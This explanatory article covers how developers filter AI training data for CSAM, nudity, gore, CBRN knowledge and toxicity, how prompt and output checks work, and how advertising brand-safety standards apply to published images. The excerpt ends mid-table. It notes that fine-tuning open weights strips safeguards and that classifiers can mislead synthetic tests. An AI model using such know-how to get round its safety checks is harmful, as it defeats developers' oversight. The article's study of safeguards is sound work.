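# Training-data filtering and industry content standards as safeguards on AI output

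## Where filtering and content standards act on an AI system

Training-data filtering is a safety method in which developers remove chosen material from the data before training an AI model on it. They use it against pornography, sexual images of children, instructions for weapons and abusive language because they expect a model trained on little of this material to be worse at producing it. Industry content standards are written rules, most of them voluntary, about what material companies consider unacceptable. The advertising industry has written some of the most detailed standards, because a company that buys advertising space by automated auction never sees most of the pages where its advertisements appear.

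Data filtering happens long before anyone uses the model, and advertising standards apply after someone has published the result. Other safeguards act in between, as one example request shows. Suppose someone writing an online article about a war asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a soldier lying shot in a street. Such a picture is lawful in most countries, but many people would rather not see it. Website owners, a model developer, a publisher, an advertiser and several firms between them each have only partial control over whether the picture is made and whether anyone earns money from it.

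### From the web to a trained model

The image generator is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description called the prompt. Such models learn from pictures paired with captions. For DALL·E 3, a 2023 image model, the pairs came from publicly available and licensed sources, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the model's safety document. Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, reported more than a billion training images for its FLUX 3 model in the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires.

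Much training data begins with a web crawl, in which software visits pages and copies them. Many language models draw a large portion of their text from the crawls run by Common Crawl. At this stage, website owners can keep their pages out by barring the crawler through a file called robots.txt or by sending an opt-out request. They cannot control copies of their content on other people's sites or in archives that a developer has already downloaded.

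Some developers do not crawl the web themselves. Black Forest Labs answered "no" when the EU form asked whether it, or anyone on its behalf, had used crawlers for FLUX 3. It listed its sources as public datasets, licensed collections, material from other suppliers under confidential agreements, data from its users and the output of its own models. Whoever assembled those datasets made the first selection, and where the agreements are confidential, outsiders cannot see how the material was chosen.

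Next, the developer filters the data it has gathered, a step called pretraining data filtering. Within the law, the developer decides what to filter out and how. The usual tools are blocklists, lists of words or names that flag an item for removal or review, and classifiers, models that score how likely an item is to be, for example, pornographic. The developer removes items that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted items (higher recall) but usually removes more harmless ones too (lower precision).

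Much filtering has nothing to do with safety. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes seven filtering stages that remove, among other things, duplicates, pictures that do not match their captions and pictures crowded with tiny text. A sharp, well-captioned war photograph passes tests of that sort. It is removed only if the developer decides to exclude violence, and developers differ on this. OpenAI wrote that it had tried to remove graphic violence and graphic sexual content from DALL·E 3's training data. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) says the company filters out nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before training, and mentions violence and gore only among the filters on its online services. A model built that way may well have learned from many graphic war photographs.

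The company gets outside help with CSAM from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity. It joined in March 2025, which gave it access to the charity's specialised tools (IWF, 2025). No statute sets limits on lawful violent content, so a developer has to set its own.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The model processes the filtered data, and whenever it makes an error, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computation, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no specific training in what to refuse.

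Nobody judges individual images during pretraining. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that if the filter missed something, the developer may discover this only at the end of the run and have to train again from scratch. They add that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

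Post-training comes next and shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Developers also ask people to rate the model's answers, then reward the model for producing the kinds that people rated well. At this stage, the developer decides whether the model should refuse to draw the soldier, draw him without the wound, or draw him as the user asked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained the product's "thinking" mode to turn a request that breaks its rules into an acceptable picture. Black Forest Labs runs several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts in its models.

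Data filtering is the only safeguard in this chain that changes what the model learns during pretraining. Post-training also changes the weights, but it starts with a model that has already been trained on the data.

### Checks on the prompt and the picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks that run after a user sends a request. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A separate monitoring model then examines the text together with any pictures the user has uploaded, and later examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tracks violence and gore as one category. Google Cloud's filters for its Gemini image service also include a violence category. Customers who build on that service partly control what it allows, because the safety settings sent with a request affect whether a picture may show a person or a face.

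A developer can tighten or loosen these checks without retraining the image model, because they don't change the model or its abilities. The last check blocks the image of the soldier only after the model has generated it.

Developers often use the same type of classifier to guard a live service and to clean training data. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, notes that a classifier that misses something in live traffic will also miss it in the training data, so a developer may prefer a larger, slower one for the data, since no user is waiting for the result.

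All this assumes a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can run its checks on every request. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Some companies take an intermediate approach, keeping the weights private but letting customers fine-tune the model through an interface.

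Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can switch off any filter outside the model, fine-tune away what post-training added, and keep the copy after the developer withdraws the release. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is therefore tamper resistance, which means making that fine-tuning slow and expensive.

Black Forest Labs offers both hosted services and open-weight models. It filters violence and gore on its hosted services. It also supplies filters with its open-weight models, and the licences for the most capable models require people to use them, but the company can't see what someone does on a home computer. It released its two smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence with no rules about content. Downloaded models retain the effects of data filtering and post-training,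 but the hosted services' checks on prompts and outputs no longer apply.

### Publication and the advertisement beside it

If the picture gets through and the writer offers it to a news site, an editor decides whether to run it, crop it or put a warning in front of it. On a social media platform, moderators make that decision under the platform's rules. The developer can do little at this stage. OpenAI attaches metadata and an invisible watermark so that others can recognise the picture as AI-generated. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to websites that misuse its models and may ban users who break its policies.

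The page also carries advertising space, so another set of crawlers and classifiers assesses it on behalf of advertisers. *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process. Specialist vendors crawl pages in advance and give each one a category and usually a risk level, because the auction for the space closes in milliseconds, too quickly to check the page then. The advertiser writes a policy on what it will not appear beside, and its agency turns the policy into settings. The buying software compares the page's classification with those settings and does not bid if they conflict. A further check can run as the advertisement loads and block it.

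Much of the vocabulary for these policies comes from the *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a now-defunct body that the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded in 2019. The framework separates the brand safety floor, which is content no advertisement should appear beside, from sensitive content that each advertiser may accept or decline, which the industry calls brand suitability. The soldier could fall into either category, because "graphic depictions of willful harm to others" fall under the floor, while breaking-news coverage of military conflict counts as medium risk. Choosing between them takes judgment, and in practice that is often left to a vendor's classifier.

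GARM closed on 8 August 2024, according to a notice on WFA's page for the framework, but its categories are still in use. The publisher DPG Media, in its *Brand Suitability Controls*, offers advertisers twelve exclusions based on the GARM list, including "Death, Injury, or Military Conflict". If the soap company has selected that exclusion, its advertisement goes elsewhere. The article stays online with the soldier in it, but the publisher has one fewer bidder for the advertising space.

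### Three meanings of "content standard"

People use the phrase "content standard" for rules about quite different objects, and much confusion follows from that.

Some standards govern what a model may produce. The developer writes them and enforces them through post-training and checks on prompts and outputs. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version ruled out sexual content involving minors altogether but allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. Under such a rule, the context of a gory picture, such as an article about war, matters as much as the gore itself.

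Other standards govern what an advertisement may contain, and would apply if a relief charity put the soldier into its fundraising advertisement. Legislators write some of these rules. In many countries, an industry-funded advertising self-regulator writes others and hears complaints. It can ask the charity to withdraw or change the advertisement, but it has no authority over the image generator.

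The GARM framework belongs to another group, the rules on what an advertisement may appear beside, which the trade calls adjacency. WFA's *GARM Adjacency Standards Framework* (2022) covers an advertisement's position relative to nearby content in particular media formats, since the meaning of "beside" differs between a web page and a video feed. Platforms add their own rules. On YouTube, Google applies default rules to every campaign and lets advertisers exclude further material that its policies permit.

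A rule on model output can stop a model from producing a violent image. Advertising rules work through money, contracts and reputation. An advertiser withholds its budget, an agency writes a condition into a deal, or a brand avoids an embarrassing screenshot. These rules don't change the model's weights, and they could affect what a model learns only indirectly, if lower revenue for violent pages led to fewer such pages and therefore less of that material in a later crawl.

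### Four kinds of unwanted material

The soldier is an example of only one kind of content that developers try to keep out. Each kind poses a different problem for filtering, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Illegal images are the clearest case for filtering. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to hold or distribute in most countries, so the law already rules it out of training sets, and the developer's task is to find it. "Known CSAM" refers to images that someone has already identified; new ones are harder to find.

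Lawful explicit images include pornography, nudity and gore, and the soldier example falls into this category. Medicine, art and journalism use some of these images, and each developer decides how much to remove. One reason to filter lawful nudity, according to Black Forest Labs, is that a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful picture.

Dangerous knowledge is mostly found in text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at assisting with harmful biology. The same papers help people develop vaccines, so specialists call this knowledge dual-use. Each page may look unobjectionable, so a filter has to select text by subject rather than tone.

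Toxic language, meaning insults, threats and hateful speech, is mostly a matter of tone. Context complicates it, since a slur may appear in an attack, a novel or a victim's testimony. Casper and colleagues class toxicity as a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, distinct from technical knowledge. A model that lacks the facts of virology must get them before it can help with a pathogen, but it needs only ordinary words to insult someone.

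## How a filter decides what to remove

Filtering software has to decide whether to keep or remove each item in a dataset, whether it is screening for weapons recipes, slurs or pornographic pictures. Datasets run to billions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers use automatic methods that range from looking up words in a list to prompting a large language model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and found that more expensive methods were not always better.

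### Lists of sites, words and files

Blocklists take the least computation. The software discards a page if the domain in its address is on a list of banned websites. Word lists are harder to use because a banned word can appear inside a harmless one, as "sex" does in "Essex". *FLUX* (2026), which describes a text dataset unrelated to Black Forest Labs' image models, checks page addresses against three word lists to handle this. Words on the first list count only when they aren't joined to other letters, words on the second count anywhere, and words on the third count only when two of them occur together. The list of banned domains removed only 0.26% of the data, and the strictest word list removed about 0.01%.

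Developers also search the text itself for listed words. Chen and colleagues compiled names associated with CBRN weapons and scored each document by how often those names appeared relative to its length, so a long history book that mentions a nerve agent once would score low. This kind of search needs no model training and almost no computing power. But it can't distinguish a page that encourages self-harm from one that helps people stop, and it misses harmful text that avoids the listed words. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most language model developers rely on simple filters of this kind, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

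For illegal images, the list contains hashes, which are short codes that child-protection organisations compute from images they have confirmed as illegal. The organisations can share these codes without sharing the images. The developer's software computes a hash for every picture in the dataset and checks it against the list. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is based on broad visual features, such as the pattern of light and dark, so a resized or recompressed copy gets a similar code. The developer sets how similar two codes must be to count as a match. Matching is fast and makes few mistakes, but it works only for known images.

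### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. One of the simplest kinds is fastText, an open-source program that treats a document as a collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. It gives each word and pair a set of numbers, averages these over the document and converts the result into a score. During training, it adjusts the numbers until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. The pair "nerve agent" can then raise the score much more than "nerve" and "agent" do separately. The program ignores word order beyond these pairs, so it can give similar scores to a paragraph recommending something and a paragraph warning against it.

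Fine-tuned language models use more of the context. The developer takes a small pretrained model, which already represents a word differently depending on its neighbours, and trains it further to output a harm score. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter model from Microsoft. It processes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a web page at once and classifies the text separately for each of five kinds of harm.

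Scoring text with a classifier takes a moderate amount of compute. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a fine-tuned classifier took 579 GPU-hours to score about 1.15 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that FastText takes orders of magnitude less compute.

Classifiers can also learn features of their training examples that are unrelated to the label. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and ran them through a widely used classifier for educational quality. The classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them, letting in text it would otherwise have excluded. They did not test a harm classifier, but one trained on angry forum posts could similarly let through a calm, well-formatted page of dangerous instructions.

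### Written definitions and paired models

A developer can write down what counts as harmful and prompt a large model to apply the definition, instead of collecting examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open-weight models for this purpose, explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. With a prompted model, the developer edits the policy text instead. OpenAI built these models to check live content, but developers can prompt a model to filter training data in the same way.

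Having a language model label every document in a large dataset can be too expensive. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026), which sought a dataset with nothing above elementary-school level, estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. Language models may also be less accurate than smaller, purpose-built filters. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its models that work from a written policy.

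Another method compares the predictions of two models. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and its loss on a document measures how badly it predicted the text:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens), over the document's n tokens

Chen and colleagues made a "canary model" that specialised in harmful CBRN text, either by fine-tuning a model on such text or by putting harmful examples in its prompt. They flagged a document if the canary predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. They compared the two models because some text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose both models have a loss (prediction error) of 2.0 on a bread recipe. The difference is zero, so the filter keeps the recipe. If a paper on nerve agents has a loss of 2.9 under the ordinary model and 2.2 under the canary, the gap of 0.7 is evidence that the paper resembles the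 harmful material. The method runs each document through two models, and Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was large and expensive at the time.

### Precision, recall and rare targets

To measure a filter, researchers run it on documents whose correct labels they know. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that really were harmful. The false-positive rate, which people often confuse with precision, is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

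F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, which combines precision and recall, runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. For a classifier that outputs a score, all three figures depend on the threshold. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. They set the threshold where F1 was highest and also tried lower thresholds, which trade precision for recall. F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is, so a developer who worries more about missing harmful documents than about losing harmless ones has reason to set a lower threshold.

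When harmful documents are rare, a classifier with good accuracy figures can still flag mostly harmless ones. In a hypothetical dataset of a billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 950,000 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
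| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

The filter leaves 50,000 harmful documents in the data and removes about 10 million harmless ones. Of the 10,940,000 documents it removes, 950,000 are harmful, so its precision is 8.7% and its F1 is about 0.16. On a test set that was half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. The scores differ because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 in the dataset, so even a small error rate on them produces about ten times as many wrong removals as correct ones.

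The effect on the model depends on which harmless documents the filter removes. Losing 1% of ordinary web text makes little difference, but if most of the 10 million were biology papers, the model could end up noticeably worse at biology.

The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* graded documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) and put 1% of them in the top grade. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, regrade 975 of these "severe" documents. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. The classifier typically erred on domain-registration records, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. The researchers accepted the low precision because their main method added short comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them. The check covered only documents the classifier had flagged as harmful, so it can't show how many harmful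 documents the classifier missed.

### Running the cheap methods first

Most documents are easy to rule out, so developers usually run a cheap method first and send only part of the data on to a more expensive one. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes the general design, called a cascade, in which a cheap model handles the items it scores confidently and an expensive model handles the rest. A threshold on the cheap model's score determines which items are passed on, and moving it trades money against accuracy.

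In general quality filtering, the steps that need little compute discard data. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German language model, reports ordering the steps so that the early ones discarded as much as possible and later ones spent no time on text that would be removed anyway. The whole process cut 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion. Li and colleagues began with a rule about the age at which children learn particular words, then ran fastText. They ran a classifier that needed 50 times as much compute only on the roughly 266 million documents that both earlier steps had placed in the same grade band.

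In a harm filter, the step that uses the least computing usually clears documents that need no further check. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a blocklist that cleared 91.58% of their pretraining documents, so a fine-tuned classifier had to check only the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training. OpenAI uses the same order in its live checks for biology and self-harm, running small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall before a slower model that applies the written policy.

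The first step needs high recall because the second step only reviews the documents that the first one flags. In the invented example, the first classifier flags 10.94 million documents, about 1% of the dataset. If a slower model then reviews them and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, the filter removes 902,500 harmful documents and about 200,000 harmless ones. The second step raises precision from 8.7% to 82%, but it also increases the number of harmful documents left in the data from 50,000 to 97,500. Real cascades may do worse, because different classifiers often misclassify the same documents.

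Outsiders have trouble comparing these designs. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data was filtered out and how much computation the filtering took.

### Anthropic's comparison

Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of method: a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted model, the loss comparison, fastText and the list of names. They tried two versions each of the prompted model and the loss comparison. They had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, written by a version of the same model trained to help with any request.

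The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on this synthetic test, with an F1 of 0.96. The fine-tuned classifier, which used a much smaller model, scored 0.94. The researchers did not rank the list of names because they had designed it to catch only some of the harm. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so they used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They also tried combining the classifier with the list of names as a parallel check and, separately, with the prompted model as a second step.

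The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. This is a much better test than F1, since the purpose of the filter is to change what a model learns. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have scored lower because it had less training.

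At their chosen threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. That is a fall of 2.9 points, which Anthropic reported as a 33% relative reduction. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25% right on average. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

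(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, because a model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 25%, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. The reduction would be 25% if both scores were at the unfavourable ends of their margins of error, and 41% if both were at the favourable ends. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise answer most of these questions correctly.

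At a threshold of 0.939, the researchers found no significant drop in the harmless abilities they tested (general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code and mathematics), although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. They chose this threshold after measuring the trade-off at several, so the published figure may be somewhat better than a new run at the same threshold would give.

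Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing them. Using the prompted model as a second step slightly raised WMDP accuracy instead of lowering it, even though the same model had come first on the synthetic test. The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. A generated answer to an exam question sticks to its subject, whereas a web page may have only two useful paragraphs in a forum thread or a scanned manual. They also suspect that labelled examples captured nuances in the definition of harm that a short prompt missed.

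Testing a classifier only on synthetic data can hide its errors on real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an image classifier that learned correct labels for synthetic images and deliberately wrong ones for real images. It did badly on real images, but a developer who tested it only on synthetic ones would not have noticed. This case was contrived, and in ordinary training the errors on the two kinds of data were somewhat correlated. A synthetic test can therefore help to discard poor classifiers, but it is weak evidence for choosing between classifiers with scores as close as 0.96 and 0.94.

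Other researchers have also seen lightweight trained classifiers beat prompted models. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a dataset for language models, cites an earlier finding that a fastText classifier trained on carefully chosen data selected high-quality text better than a large model asked whether each document was helpful.

### Writing down what counts as harm

All these methods depend on someone's idea of harm, expressed as a word list, a set of labels or a written policy. Harm is hard to define for CBRN weapons because the knowledge is dual-use, and for hate, sex or self-harm because it depends heavily on context. Mendu and colleagues tried to account for context by replacing the usual safe and toxic labels with three. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm. "Topical" pages discuss it neutrally or critically, as a news report, a medical guide or a history of riots would. "Toxic"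 pages promote the harm or help people carry it out, such as a call for racial violence.

The researchers applied the labels to five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health disinformation and political radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. A page could fall into several categories. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two cleaned-up web datasets, C4 and FineWeb.

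| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The cleaned datasets contain far less toxic sexual material than the raw crawl, which fits their use of keyword filters. Toxic pages on self-inflicted harm are rarer in C4 than in the raw crawl but more common in FineWeb. In the other three categories, toxic pages are about as common in the cleaned datasets as in the raw crawl, or more common. Topical pages are more common after cleaning because quality filters discard many shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of news, health and legal pages. Mendu and colleagues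 want to keep topical pages because a model needs them to discuss such subjects sensibly.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the accuracy of the prompt. Mendu and colleagues tested the prompt on 491 pages labelled by two in-house experts, who discussed their disagreements. Overall, its precision in identifying toxic pages was 0.87 and its recall was 0.79. For self-inflicted harm, precision was only 0.59, so the 1.6% in FineWeb may include many pages that were not toxic. For hate and violence, recall was 0.61, and the main source of error was pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. FineWeb contains more news than Common Crawl, so these errors may affect its figures more.

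The prompt also worked poorly on other models. Recall fell to 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with its smaller Gemma 2 and 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Mendu and colleagues expected a decline because they had tuned the wording on GPT-4o. How well a written definition of harm works thus depends on the model that applies it, so a developer who switches models has to test the definition again.

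HarmFormer was trained on about 253,000 of the pages labelled using the prompt. Its F1 for toxic content was 0.85, slightly above the prompt's 0.83, but its test labels also came from the prompt, so the score mostly measures how well it imitates GPT-4o. Many of its false alarms were again news reports, and its F1 for hate and violence was only 0.51. On a separate public test set of sentences from OpenAI, HarmFormer scored 0.73, the prompt 0.80, and Perspective API, a common toxicity detector, 0.66.

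A more carefully written policy helps, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends headings and clear categories instead of an essay. But the models still make many mistakes when several policies apply at once. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the much bigger GPT-5 scored 43.2% on OpenAI's own test, which counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly.

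Better wording cannot settle some disagreements about what is harmful. Mendu and colleagues, who studied only English pages, give the example of a page recommending head massage, which could offend people in cultures that hold the head sacred. Political categories such as ideological harm are more contentious. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety techniques, points out that keyword filters are suited to removing particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove a whole viewpoint. A government could adapt a filter for health disinformation to find criticism of its own health policy by changing only the definition or the labelled examples.

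## Sexual and violent images in the training data of image generators

Developers started removing sexual and violent pictures from training data with little evidence of how well this would work. In later experiments, image generators trained on filtered data produced fewer explicit pictures, but a model whose training images had all passed four classifiers still produced some.

### DALL·E 2 and the images of women

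OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how the company filtered the hundreds of millions of captioned images in the training data for its second image generator. Staff wrote a specification for two categories, graphic violence and sexual content, and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples of each to train classifiers. To reduce false alarms, they then set the threshold low enough to flag nearly all violating images and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. This could not find violating images the classifier missed, so they also took violating images it tended to misclassify and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones to label.

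For the final run, OpenAI put recall ahead of precision, reasoning that teaching the model more later would be much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break the company's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit or graphic material when asked for it, though the company published no figures. Filtering also worsened a gender imbalance in images for the prompt "a ceo", which showed more men than women without filtering and almost only men with it.

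OpenAI found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. It suspected two causes: the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased.

The company corrected for this by making some of the surviving images count for more in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image this weight:

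weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of finding the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made less common. After reweighting, both words were within 1% of their original frequencies. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are a rough proxy. Giving extra weight to the remaining pictures of women also does not restore the variety of those removed. In its system card for DALL·E 3 a year later, OpenAI again pointed to sexualised images of women and to biases the filter may have learned.

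### Stable Diffusion 2 and LAION's scores

Stability AI, which develops the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, filtered its training images with a public classifier. The images came from LAION-5B, the non-profit LAION's collection of more than five billion captioned web images. LAION also supplies the classifier, which scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be "not safe for work" (NSFW), which here mainly means pornographic. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative.

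If the scores were accurate probabilities, an image scoring just over 0.1 would be harmless nine times out of ten. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used a threshold of 0.2 on LAION-Pop, a set of about 600,000 high-resolution images, and over 90% of the images scored below it. Like Stability AI, they called their threshold conservative, although it was twice as high, so the word means little unless the threshold and dataset are also given.

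In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) filtered a pool of about 120 million images for an open dataset by running three NSFW detectors and removing any image that at least one flagged. They found that images just above one detector's cut-off were mostly mildly unsafe or even safe, with nudity typically in sculptures and paintings. This filtering removed 1.19 million images and, together with an earlier check against LAION's revised list, cut the pool by 2.1%.

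Some users objected to Stability AI's filter. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of the Unstable Diffusion community, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, replied that users could fine-tune the model on explicit images. This addressed the complaint, but it also meant that the filter would not stop anyone willing to do the extra training.

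Researchers then compared the filtered versions, 2.0 and 2.1, with version 1.4, which was trained without this filter. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, counted images with exposed body parts. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports a similar count of explicit content. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, estimated how likely prompts in a sexual category were to produce an inappropriate image.

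| Test | Version 1.4 | Filtered version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 796 images | 417 (version 2.0) | 48% |
| *Subspace Projection* | 376 detections | 197 (version 2.1) | 48% |
| Brack and colleagues | 29% of images | 23% (2.0), 22% (2.1) | 21%, 24% |

Brack and colleagues may have found a smaller effect partly because one of their two classifiers tends to flag unobjectionable pictures, and false alarms on both models shrink the relative difference between them. All three tests used I2P, a set of about 4,700 real user prompts that are unusually likely to produce inappropriate images, often when the user didn't ask for them. I2P is a mild test by current standards. Ziv and Sharif found nudity in 4% of a newer model's images on I2P and in 32% on a set of explicit prompts. The results in the table are therefore better evidence about accidental nudity than about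 nudity that users request.

The filter may not account for the whole reduction, because Stability AI also trained version 2 from scratch with a different text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image-making part of the model. Gandikota and colleagues say the retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours and note that needing this much computation makes it hard to trace a change in a model's abilities to a particular change in its data.

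Some researchers instead argued against heavy filtering. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which introduced I2P, advises against removing all inappropriate images, because its method steers the model away from unwanted content during image generation, which requires that the training data include examples of that content. Brack and colleagues used this kind of steering to reduce version 1.4's rate on sexual prompts from 29% to 5%, a much larger reduction than filtering had achieved. They added that norms differ between societies and applications, while a filter fixes one definition of inappropriate content before training.

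Their results weaken the argument that steering needs unfiltered data, because steering worked slightly better on the filtered models, bringing version 2.0 down to 4% and version 2.1 to 3%. Partial filtering had evidently left these models enough to steer away from. Steering also happens while the model is running, so anyone with a copy of the weights can turn it off.

### A controlled experiment

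In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model many times, changing only the training images to isolate their effect. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs as well as the Technical University of Darmstadt, and the company supplied some of the computing.

The base dataset held 7.94 million pictures, all of them made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier covering nine categories from nudity to animal cruelty, labelled 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The researchers removed these for one model and duplicated them for two others, raising the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. They also trained on smaller random subsets. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers judged the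 results. LlavaGuard's figures were:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
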